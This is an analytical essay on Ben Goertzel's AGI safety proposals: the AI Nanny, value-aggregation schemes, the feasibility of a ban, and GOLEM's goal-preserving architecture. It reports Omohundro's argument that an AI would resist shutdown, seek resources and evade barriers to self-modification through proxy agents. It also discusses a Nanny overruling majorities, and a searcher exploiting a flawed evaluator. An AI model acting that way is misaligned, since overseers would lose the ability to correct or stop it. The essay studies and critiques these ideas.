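# Ben Goertzel's AGI safety proposals: the AI Nanny, GOLEM and nine ways to make open-source AGI friendlier

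## The problem Goertzel set himself, and why he ruled out both a proof and a ban

Between 2010 and 2014 the American computer scientist Ben Goertzel published three proposals for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer. AGI is AI that can learn and reason across the range of tasks humans can handle, or beyond it. The AI Nanny is a somewhat superhuman AGI that would temporarily hold back dangerous technology. GOLEM is a design meant to keep an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites its own program. The other proposal, which he wrote with Joel Pitt, lists nine measures that would raise the odds of a good outcome without guaranteeing one. Goertzel based this work on his judgements that nobody is likely to prove an advanced AGI safe and that governments are very unlikely to ban it.

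Goertzel trained as a mathematician and was trying to build AGI himself. In these years he worked on OpenCog, an open-source project he co-founded in 2008. Its design combines explicit goals, several kinds of memory and a probabilistic reasoning engine. OpenCog was started with help from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that studied the dangers of AGI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Goertzel was for a time the institute's Director of Research. The institute then dropped OpenCog from its focus. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser, as he explained in an October 2010 blog post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reprinted.

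Goertzel published this work in pieces between 2010 and 2014. In March 2010 he blogged about a way to choose an AGI's goals, and that October he attacked the Singularity Institute's view of the risk. *H+ Magazine* ran his AI Nanny article in 2011. In 2012 he published a paper on the AI Nanny and another, with Pitt, on the nine measures. He had sketched GOLEM in 2010 and published a journal article on it in 2014.

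All of them concern what might happen after the first AGI works. An AGI that understood its own source code could improve it, and the improved version would be better at finding the next improvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Later writers call it the Singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI far beyond human intelligence changes the world faster than people can follow. The speed of the process is uncertain, because each gain helps with further research but the easiest gains come first. Yudkowsky and colleagues expect it to be fast, partly because plenty of cheap hardware may already be available when the right software is written. Goertzel is less sure, but he also thinks the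 danger is worth planning for.

The term for the good outcome, "Friendly" AI, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, who used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* to mean a benevolent AI. The capital letter marks his sense of the word. Goertzel describes a Friendly AI as one that promotes human joy and growth and respects people's freedom to choose.

### The case against a proof

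Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, see three obstacles to proving that an AGI is Friendly. A proof would probably take dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal statement of what "Friendly" means, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise human morality. If the proof depends on properties of the physical environment, someone has to formalise the environment too, and physics still lacks a complete and consistent theory. More generally, Goertzel and Pitt find it implausible on its face that we could be strongly certain how beings far more intelligent than ourselves will behave, although they "would love to be proven wrong".

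The shortage of mathematics is the least solid of these three obstacles, because it is a forecast about difficulty that weakens as mathematics advances. The other two concern what a proof would have to contain, so faster theorem-proving does not remove them. Some researchers have since set out to model the physical world for this purpose. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a programme document for the British research agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) proposes combining mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world, and urges that work on such models begin now as a basis for provable safety. Dalrymple therefore agrees with Goertzel and Pitt about what a proof would need, but does not share their pessimism about achieving it.

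Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee about what an AGI is trying to do, given its knowledge, which is narrower than a proof about what will result. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer, that it will beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. A guarantee of this kind looks more feasible because program code runs on a chip that is almost perfectly deterministic. It also matters more, in their view, because an AI whose tactic fails can update its model of the world and try again, while a self-modifying AI may have to make a million changes to its code in a row without a catastrophic one.

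Yudkowsky gave his reason for insisting on proof in a 2005 comment that MIRI later quoted. He argued that the steps of a proof do not fail independently, so if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. With any weaker kind of assurance, small chances of error add up over a million rewrites.

MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) concedes that no AGI can be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because the formal definition may leave out something people care about and the proof itself may contain a mistake. In cryptography, for example, Michael Rabin's "provably secure" encryption of 1979 turned out to be much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message, which the formal security requirements had not covered. MIRI still considered a proof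 necessary: "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work."

So the objection from physics mostly does not apply to what Yudkowsky is aiming for. It still applies in part, because a goal such as "benefit humans" has to keep referring to humans while the AI revises its picture of the world, and a proof about code alone does not obviously guarantee that. The objection from definition applies fully. MIRI concedes it, and even expects Friendliness to be much harder to define correctly than security.

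### Three ways to define the goal

Yudkowsky's candidate for the definition was coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In a plain sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. CEV extends this idea from people's knowledge to their character. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and had "grown up farther together", and it would act where those wishes agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself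 or shut down rather than guess.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) distrusts extrapolating what people would want if they were better. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of a hatred that a better Fred would disown, so the murder drops out of Fred's extrapolated volition. Goertzel applies the same reasoning to a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother, but a better Fred would disown that reason, so the wedding drops out too. Goertzel thinks most people would be very wary of a machine that overruled them in this way. The present Fred might also grow into many different Freds, and the answer may depend on how one averages them.

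The marriage example is a good test of extrapolating one man's wishes, but a weaker objection to the whole scheme. CEV acts only when many people strongly agree, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be slow to impose anything positive and quick to heed a "no", so a case like Fred's wedding would rarely come up.

Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), starts from the goals and beliefs that people actually have. He calls a set of goals and beliefs a "gobs", and treats the two together because what a goal means usually depends on beliefs. Given a population with many different gobses, a program searches for a single gobs that does as well as possible on four counts:

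- logical consistency
- compactness
- average similarity to the gobses in the population
- the evidence for the beliefs it contains

This definition leaves open, among other things, how to average, how to measure evidence and how to trade one criterion against another. Goertzel sees this as an advantage and suspects that CEV would have as many free parameters if anyone specified it as precisely. He also gives a technical reason for searching directly instead of refining step by step. When he used OpenCog's type of probabilistic logic to repair an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time, the result was sometimes very far from the original set, even when there was a consistent set close to it. He did not present CAV as provably beneficial, and doubted that CEV would be either.

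Goertzel and Pitt compare CEV and CAV using the example of Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV leaves the desire out of Bob's contribution because of his aspiration. CAV ignores the aspiration but also leaves the desire out, because it is presumably rare and does not fit the most compact and consistent overall model of human values.

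Both methods spare the Martians here, but their results could differ if most people shared both Bob's desire and his aspiration. CEV would still tend to drop the killing. CAV might well keep it, since similarity to the population would now count in its favour. Only the requirement for consistency would count against it, because valuing nonviolence is inconsistent with wanting a massacre. Goertzel accepted the general point, writing that CAV would probably inherit more of the "bad" aspects of humanity than CEV and would change as humanity changed.

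By 2012 he and Pitt had renamed the idea coherent blended volition (CBV), because readers took CAV to mean an average of people's views. A blend is supposed to combine the essential elements of each view into a new and harmonious whole, and the people concerned have to agree that it includes enough of their own view. Goertzel and Pitt do not apply CBV to Bob's case. Presumably he would talk with others, the blend would include his nonviolence but not the killing, and he would have to accept the result. Because people reconcile the values instead of a program, CBV meets the complaint about machines overruling Fred. But if Bob refuses to give up his wish, either he has something close to a veto or the group needs a rule for outvoting him. Neither CAV nor CBV supplies the formal definition that a proof would need.

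### Is an unproven AGI almost surely fatal?

Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the view, which he attributed to the Singularity Institute, that an advanced AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. He could find no clear argument for it in print, so he put one together in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). In that argument, an AGI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably improve itself very fast and become a superhuman mind. Human values are complex and fragile, and few possible minds fit them well enough to keep people around, so this one probably would not. Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense if one accepts its premises, but he did not accept them.

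The dispute came to a head in letters that Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's Executive Director, exchanged between January and March 2012, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon of the institute had defended the Scary Idea before his students at Rutgers University in 2010 by saying that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would have practically no chance of being Friendly. He replied that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He proposed to give an AGI a Friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and integrate it into society. By his account, she then fell back on the far weaker claim that the risk was not zero and the stakes were high.

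Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever parts of the argument held up under an attempt to formalise it.

This only partly helps Goertzel, because the lack of an argument for near-certain doom is not evidence of safety. His own position also rested on intuition at a crucial point. Muehlhauser held that intelligence and goals are independent, so a superhuman machine could keep pursuing the goal of turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel suspected that no such machine is possible, because real systems are never driven wholly by explicit goals and would drift away from stupid ones. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. The suspicion also raises a problem for his own design for holding goals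 fixed, because good goals might drift too.

### The argument that nobody will ban AGI

The two camps largely agreed that waiting was not a realistic option, though one can reject the Scary Idea and still want to wait. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it gives competitors. Muehlhauser opened the dialogue by listing points he and Goertzel agreed on, including that humans are unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.

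Goertzel and Pitt centre their argument on an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes it broadly evident to the public and policy makers that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term. They argue that some nations might then impose a ban, but others would press on and benefit. The technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. Cheating would be easy because AGI research lacks the large physical effects that tend to make nuclear weapons programmes observable from a distance. A failed ban could be worse than none, since it would move the work from cooperating countries to "rogue nations" that care less about ethics. Goertzel and Pitt allow that if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, there might be time to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

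A ban on AGI would be hard to define because useful narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular jobs, shades into early AGI. The law would have to set the level of intelligence at which a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot becomes illegal. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests of progress toward AGI and reached no definitive conclusion. Enforcement looks just as hopeless, because an inspector would have to stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical formula with a better learning algorithm. Goertzel and Pitt found few historical cases of rich economies slowing a vaguely defined and profitable technology over speculative long-term risks. Nuclear power did slow down, but it is a single, clearly defined sector with immediate dangers.

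### The record to December 2026

The central prediction has held so far. No ban on AGI research exists, although something like the Sputnik moment has arguably arrived. Some of the supporting arguments have held up better than others.

The problem of definition looks easier to solve than it did in 2012, because training the most capable systems now takes far more computing power than training other AI. A law could cover only those systems, without having to separate narrow AI from AGI across the whole economy. It would miss a dangerous system that needed little computing power, but it would not restrict the call-centre chatbot or the house-cleaning robot.

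The claim about monitoring has aged worst. Goertzel and Pitt thought a small team could write an AGI in secret, but training the most capable systems now takes very large data centres, whose size, power supply and cooling make them hard to hide from a foreign government's satellites. AGI development therefore now has some of the physical visibility that Goertzel and Pitt attributed only to nuclear weapons in their 2012 paper.

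A ban would be hard to enforce by watching buildings from outside, because a building's power supply does not reveal which programs run inside it, a finished model can be copied to much smaller machines, and better algorithms may reduce the hardware that a dangerous system needs. A treaty would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres as well as satellites above them, and rival states would have to let the inspectors in. States that expect to gain by defecting have little reason to agree, which remains the strongest part of Goertzel and Pitt's case.

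## The AI Nanny: an AGI that would police technology for a limited time

Goertzel proposed to solve the problem of enforcement by giving the job to an AGI. The academic version of the idea responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that human-level AI would lead to AI above the human level, and then to AI far above it, unless something stopped the process. He called such obstacles "defeaters". A war or a shortage of resources would be a situational defeater. A motivational defeater, the kind he thought most likely, is a lack of will to continue or a will to stop others from continuing.

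Chalmers doubted that governments could keep up active prevention indefinitely. When he raised the question at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent the technology, because a foreign power might then build it first. But he noted that the first AIs above human level might be able to block further progress, as long as the first one did not greatly value creating a successor.

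Goertzel's paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) describes a scenario in which people deliberately build an AI Nanny, with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, to hold back the Singularity. The delay might last until humanity understood how to bring about a Singularity in a positive way, or "eternally". Goertzel's magazine article *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) had already set out the temporary version in detail, with a list of features, a five-premise argument and answers to critics.

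### What the Nanny would be and do

The 2011 article describes a general class of systems and leaves the engineering open. The Nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and physical. It would control a massive force of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and automated buildings. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve an explicit set of goals, and its programmers would build in seven:

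- a strong inhibition against changing its preprogrammed goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence
- a mandate to hand the world over, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of basic goods
- a mandate to block new technologies that could stop it from achieving its other goals
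- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance
- a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. He picked the figure of 200 years arbitrarily, for convenience.

The mandate to prevent technologies has an odd scope, because it protects the Nanny's ability to do its work and mentions people only indirectly. It covers an engineered plague because a plague would undo the Nanny's work on disease, but it would also cover a device for switching the Nanny off.

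### The five premises

Goertzel bases the case for building a Nanny on five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a good Singularity.
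5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

The fifth is a value judgement, as he points out. The others are empirical claims, which he considers likely but not certain.

The historian Bess (2020) shares Goertzel's doubts about a halt. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, he thinks humanity should not build such machines until someone can show that they are reliably stable and obedient, but he expects the logic of arms races to be hard to resist. A Nanny also has political requirements, however. When critics told Goertzel that it would take a world government, he answered "yes it would … sort of". Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. He expected cooperation to become much easier once leaders saw how serious the risks were. But leaders alarmed enough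 to put a machine in charge of the world might also be alarmed enough to sign and enforce a treaty, which would make a halt practicable. One possible answer is that a treaty depends on governments complying year after year, whereas a Nanny requires their agreement only until it is running.

To illustrate how causing damage gets easier, Goertzel imagines a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training teaming up with terrorists, first today and then a couple of decades later. This worry is plausible for biology, but it fits AI less well as long as training the most capable systems takes very large data centres. The premise also leaves out defence. Better technology helps people who make vaccines or repair software, so the argument holds only if attackers gain more than defenders.

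The premise about monitoring fits poorly with another of his replies. He told critics who thought the surveillance would be too hard to build that the technology was advancing very fast, and cited David Brin's prediction that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. If that is right, people will have plenty of information and lack only the time and skill to interpret it. Narrow AI could do much of the sifting and leave the decisions to human officials, which would be a smaller step than handing control to an AGI.

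Someone could reject the fifth premise and still want a Nanny, in which case they would choose the permanent one from the 2012 paper. Those who accept the premise may wonder whether 200 years already counts as "very long". Goertzel also suggests that people could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of hundred years if nobody has solved the hard problems by then. The proposal doesn't limit how often they could do this, so repeated relaunches might make a temporary Nanny permanent.

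Even if all five premises are true, it does not quite follow that building a Nanny is "probably a good idea". Building one must also be less likely to lead to disaster than not building one. Goertzel accepts that this is the real question, but he does not estimate either risk.

### How much easier would a Nanny be?

Most of the technical dispute concerns the fourth premise. Goertzel thought that a determined effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could produce a Nanny in a couple of decades, through a series of research breakthroughs and a lot of engineering. He thought Yudkowsky's plan for a vastly superhuman Friendly AI would need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science.

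Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a Friendly AI, according to LessWrong's summary of their paper. In 2011, Goertzel had already rejected as "wholly implausible" another critic's stronger claim that a Nanny would be harder to create than a Friendly AI. He argued that a self-improving AI has to keep its goals through radical changes to itself, which raises thorny philosophical and technical problems, and that creating something far more intelligent than oneself involves a large and probably irreducible uncertainty. He considered a Nanny "merely" a very difficult, very large science and engineering project.

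This reply identifies one problem that the Nanny mostly avoids, since it is not supposed to change itself much. The reply does not cover the problem of stating the goals correctly. To obey the inhibition about majorities, for example, the Nanny has to work out what billions of people would oppose if they knew what was coming. That is a limited form of the extrapolation in CEV, which Goertzel distrusted. He admits that specifying the goals is a tough problem without a perfect solution. His safeguard is the mandate to be open-minded about misinterpretation, but he concedes that the Nanny might misinterpret this mandate too.

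An AI Nanny is probably easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence, but it is much less clear that it is significantly easier. A mistake in its goals would also be very dangerous, because it would start with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers wrote that even if a Nanny is feasible, it is certainly much harder to build than a regular AI of the same intelligence. By the time someone finishes a Nanny at level *n*, there will probably be a regular AI at level *n* + 1, and the Nanny will be obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but Chalmers doubted that such coordination was feasible. If a single breakaway group succeeded before the Nanny was ready, the world could be worse off than if nobody had tried to build one. He still thought the idea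 deserved serious consideration.

Open-source software makes the problem worse. Suppose ten teams start with copies of one AGI codebase. One team decides to build a Nanny, so it has to write and test the seven goals, connect the surveillance systems and negotiate with governments. The other nine skip this work and concentrate on making the program more intelligent. Unless the Nanny team is much bigger or faster, at least one rival will finish before it. When critics asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel told them to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, but that comparison works only if the Nanny is finished before its rivals.

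The Nanny team could keep its code secret, but outsiders would then have more reason to distrust it. Critics already feared that the builders would add a hidden override and make the Nanny obey them alone. Goertzel replied that the builders have a reason not to add one, since anyone who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password. He added that an "open, international, democratic" process would reduce the danger further. The first reply is weak because honest builders would face the same suspicion, and builders with a working override could order the Nanny to protect them. Openness is a better answer, but if it extends to the code, it also helps the nine rival teams.

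### Omohundro's "basic AI drives"

Some critics cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would seek resources and protect itself. Goertzel called Omohundro's paper "an instant classic" but described its arguments as mainly evolutionary. In his view, they apply to an AI that competes for survival with others of roughly equal power. The Nanny would have no equals and would prevent any from appearing, so the arguments would not apply to it unless someone got past its defences or it met alien minds.

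This describes only part of the argument. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk based on the paper, Omohundro (2009) does argue from evolution and economics that agents become more rational because competitors exploit irrational behavior. But he then says that this pressure works only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would consider every possible weakness. His other arguments do not depend on competitors. A chess robot resists being turned off because it cannot play chess while off, and it gathers resources because more space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal.

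Omohundro also says that an AI will treat operating system barriers to self-improvement as problems to solve. He says an AI with a built-in "revulsion" to changing its own source code may build proxy agents to run the modified computations, or add a new layer of software and change that instead.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* returned to the subject in April 2012. Goertzel accepted that some means, such as resources, help with a wide range of goals. But he didn't think this meant many AGIs would pursue them, unless something like natural selection had shaped those AGIs, and he thought careful engineers could build them differently. Muehlhauser replied that planning alone would tend to lead AGIs to pursue such means, because an intelligent system looks for plans that achieve its goals and so tends to choose whatever helps with most plans. He added that a superhuman AGI would find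 ways around any hard-wired rule against doing so, and explained in the comments that he meant rules outside the machine's explicit goals.

That qualification helps Goertzel, because he lists the Nanny's inhibitions among its goals. If a result is bad according to the Nanny's goals, the Nanny has no reason to look for a clever way to bring it about. Omohundro agrees that AIs will normally want to preserve their goals, which supports Goertzel's reply to critics who feared that the Nanny would turn into a selfish dictator. Goertzel told them that power corrupts people because of human psychology and need not corrupt a machine.

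The wording of the inhibition still matters. Omohundro's revulsion is part of the AI's goals too, and it fails because it applies to only one kind of act, so the AI can reach the same result in other ways. The Nanny has an inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence. A Nanny with a mandate to abolish disease could obey this and still build a separate, more intelligent machine to do the medical research. The programmers could extend the inhibition to cover every AI more intelligent than the Nanny, but this would conflict with the requirement that the Nanny hand the world over to such an AI.

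### Who builds the successor?

That handover creates a conflict between two of the seven goals. The Nanny has reason to prevent any technology that could threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, and an AI more intelligent than itself is an obvious example. Yet it must give control to such an AI within 200 years.

Goertzel seems to expect people to develop the Nanny's successor, since he writes of 200 years of research and development under the Nanny's protection. The Nanny would then have to let people learn how to build a superintelligence while stopping anyone from building one too soon. These are hard to separate, especially in software, where the last step from a design to a working system may be small. The Nanny could avoid this problem by building the successor itself, but it would then have to solve the problem of Friendly AI on humanity's behalf. The mandate also requires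 only that the successor be "more intelligent". Read literally, it would require the Nanny to hand over to an unfriendly AI in year 200 if no other were available. To launch the Nanny again at that point, people would have to change its goals, despite its strong inhibition against changing them, or replace it with a slightly more intelligent Nanny that could count as the successor.

Suppose instead that researchers solve the problem in year 20. The mandate is worded as "within" 200 years, so the Nanny could step down at once. But when a critic complained that people would have to wait another 180 years, Goertzel agreed and recommended patience, saying that if the Nanny is working well, nobody will die in the meantime and everyone will be having a pretty good time. His reply treats the 200 years as a fixed term and assumes that the Nanny has made rapid progress against involuntary death. If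 it has not, people who could have been saved will die during the wait. An early handover is also risky, because someone has to decide whether the solution is real, and a team with a persuasive but mistaken design could end the Nanny's protection 180 years early.

Goertzel does not rank the goals, which matters when most people dislike the policing. Suppose the Nanny considers a company's new technology dangerous, but 80% of humanity would oppose shutting it down. If the inhibition about majorities takes priority, the Nanny must leave the company alone, and it can stop dangerous technologies only when most people would not object. If the mandate to prevent dangerous technology takes priority, the majority has no real check on the Nanny. The result also depends on what people would know in the imagined vote. Many might change their minds if they understood the danger as well as the Nanny did,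 so the Nanny could overrule the actual majority on the grounds that a better-informed one would agree with it. The Nanny would also have ample opportunity to influence what the majority thinks if it controlled teacher robots, one of Goertzel's examples.

None of the seven goals requires the Nanny to switch itself off if people come to regret building it. Goertzel's reply to the objection that someone might see a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake, was "Oops." Elsewhere he says it would be important to get a feel for a Nanny before giving it too much power, which suggests a period of testing. The mandate to be open-minded would help if the Nanny had misunderstood a goal, but not if it had perfectly understood a bad one.

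Goertzel agreed with critics who called the AI Nanny odious, but said that government is odious too and apparently necessary. He challenged them to find a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic. The challenge is fair to anyone who thinks the danger is as great as he did, but it is weaker against someone who doubts one of the first three premises, because that person already sees doing without a Nanny as a realistic alternative.

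### Building a Nanny out of a neural network

Goertzel thought the difficulty of turning an AGI into a Nanny would depend on how the AGI worked. It would probably not be very difficult for systems such as OpenCog, in which designers write down the goals explicitly. It might be harder for an AGI that closely copied the human brain, if its designers had a relatively weak understanding of its representations and dynamics. He expected systems like OpenCog to arrive first.

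The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside them, and the program contains no list of goals that an engineer could edit. Developers can train a network to follow written principles, but they must then check how well the training worked. A network that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in situations the tests didn't cover.

A Nanny would face many such situations, because nobody can practice controlling the whole world. By Goertzel's own reasoning, today's methods are therefore a poor basis for a Nanny. His optimism about this step depended on a kind of AGI that has not been built.

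### Later views of the Nanny

Few later writers on AI risk adopted the proposal. In a survey written with Kaj Sotala, Yampolskiy (2015) listed the approaches the two considered most promising, and the AI Nanny was not among them. They favoured regulation, merging with machines, confining AGIs, AIs that only answer questions, and AIs with deliberately weakened motivation for the medium term, and AIs that learn human values and AIs with human-like architectures for the long term.

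Goertzel has since moved towards decentralised AGI, which is hard to combine with the AI Nanny. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira introduces him as believing that AGI is more likely to benefit humanity if it develops openly than if a few companies, governments or armies control it. The description of a 2026 talk in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI* presents a decentralised network as a way to stop any single corporation or state from capturing AGI. These views are compatible with his wish for an open and international process to build the Nanny, but the Nanny would concentrate more power in one system than any company or government has today. A network of AIs that police one another would fit his later views better.

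In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) also wrote that superintelligent AGIs will probably abandon their explicit goal systems as they modify themselves, and that intelligence will develop however much people try to constrain it. The first claim need not apply to a Nanny, which is only mildly superhuman and has a strong inhibition against modifying itself. The second is harder to reconcile with the proposal, because the Nanny's job is to constrain the development of intelligence, both in other machines and in itself, for up to 200 years.

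## GOLEM: a design meant to keep an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself

The AI Nanny would have a strong inhibition against changing its goals, but Goertzel does not explain in his description of it how programmers could make that inhibition last. GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) is his attempt at a mechanism for keeping goals fixed. He intended it for systems more ambitious than the Nanny that would keep rewriting themselves until they were far more intelligent than people.

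In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) describes the danger of goal drift, in which an AGI starts with one top-level goal, gradually modifies its own code, and ends up with different goals as an unintended side effect. For example, an AI whose goal is to reduce illness might plan faster by counting hospital admissions instead of estimating how ill people are. If later versions build on that shortcut, the AI may end up pursuing low admissions for their own sake and turning patients away. Goertzel offered some mathematical ideas about the problem but stressed that he had proved nothing, and he left open how serious drift would be in practice.

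Two years later, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010) called a system "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long time. Goertzel split the task of building a predictably beneficial AGI into giving the system a beneficial goal and making it steadfast. CAV, his blend of the values people actually hold, was a candidate for the goal. The new post dealt with steadfastness, which does not depend on whether the goal is good.

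The post's title comes from a Chinese friend of Goertzel's, who told him that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel realised that his design already had such a part. He later renamed the design GOLEM, and in *GOLEM* (2014) he argues that it may preserve an AGI's initial goals while radically improving its general intelligence. Müller's (2014) editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, writes of GOLEM preserving its "initial caring goals", but the design would preserve callous goals just as well.

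### The seven parts

GOLEM is a meta-architecture, a fixed outer structure that selects and replaces the programs running inside it. The 2010 post divides GOLEM into seven parts.

| Part | What it does | Can the AI replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores how well any possible future world fulfils the goal | No, it sits outside the AI |
| Historical Repository | Stores the AI's past states and actions, and information about its past environment | No, but its contents grow |
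| Operating Program | Governs what the AI does at a given time | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates the odds that a given Operating Program will lead to a given world | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on whatever measure it receives | Yes |
| Tester | Checks how well a candidate Predictor would have predicted the past | No |
| Metaprogram | Uses the Searcher to find replacements, and divides resources among the searches | No |

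A "world" here includes the AI's internal programs as well as its environment, so the Goal Evaluator can give a low score to a future in which the AI has dismantled part of the meta-architecture.

Goertzel doesn't prescribe an order for the searches, but one cycle might go like this:

1. The Metaprogram has the Searcher look for a better Predictor. The Tester runs each candidate on the stored history and compares its predictions with what happened.
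2. The Metaprogram has the Searcher look for a better Searcher. The Predictor judges each candidate by the quality of the programs it finds.
3. The Searcher looks for a better Operating Program. For each candidate, the Predictor estimates the odds of various future worlds and the Goal Evaluator scores those worlds.
4. The Metaprogram installs the candidate with the best expected score. The new program acts, and the Historical Repository records the results.

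An existing system such as OpenCog could supply the first Predictor and Searcher. After enough cycles, nothing of OpenCog might remain.

The main attraction of this arrangement is that the same evaluator judges every candidate. Without a fixed evaluator, version 50 of a self-modifying AI judges version 51 by whatever goals version 50 happens to have, so small errors can build up. In GOLEM, if version 50 is slightly wrong, the next search can correct it, provided version 50 has not done anything irreversible in the meantime. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry that small chances of error add up over a million rewrites.

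### A worked example of the selection rule

Goertzel states the rule in words: the Metaprogram chooses the Operating Program with "the maximum expected goal achievement". As a formula, each program P gets the score

score(P) = Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds W, Pr(W | P) is the Predictor's estimate of the probability that P leads to W, and G(W) is the Goal Evaluator's score for W.

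In an invented example with two possible worlds, the evaluator gives world A 0.9 and world B 0.2. Program 1 has a 70% chance of leading to A and a 30% chance of leading to B, so its score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Program 2 has an even chance of leading to either world, so it scores 0.55. The Metaprogram correctly installs program 1 because it has the higher score.

Now suppose the Searcher improves and finds program 3, which leads to world C with a probability of 80% and otherwise to world B. World C is worthless, but the flawed evaluator gives it 1.0. Program 3 therefore scores 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 and beats program 1, although its true worth is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

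The AI has the same evaluator and pursues the same goal as before, but with more skill, so goal drift did not cause this. The AI did more good when it was less intelligent because the old Searcher was too weak to find program 3. A more powerful Searcher examines more programs and is more likely to find one that the evaluator badly overrates. GOLEM therefore needs a better evaluator as the AI's intelligence grows, but the evaluator is one of the parts that stay fixed.

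### The conjecture

The guarantee Yudkowsky wanted about an AI's aims would have to survive every rewrite. Goertzel thought this should not be very hard to prove if one assumed a fixed meta-architecture instead of allowing unlimited self-modification. He conjectured that his AI would maintain its architecture while seeking to maximise its goal, on three conditions:

- the goal includes preserving the meta-architecture
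- the Goal Evaluator does its job correctly
- nobody tampers with the underlying hardware

Goertzel wrote that he had got partway through a proof the day before, then turned to more practical matters. The 2014 article offers what he calls an "informal but careful argument" that GOLEM *may* be capable of preserving its goals, which is much weaker than a theorem.

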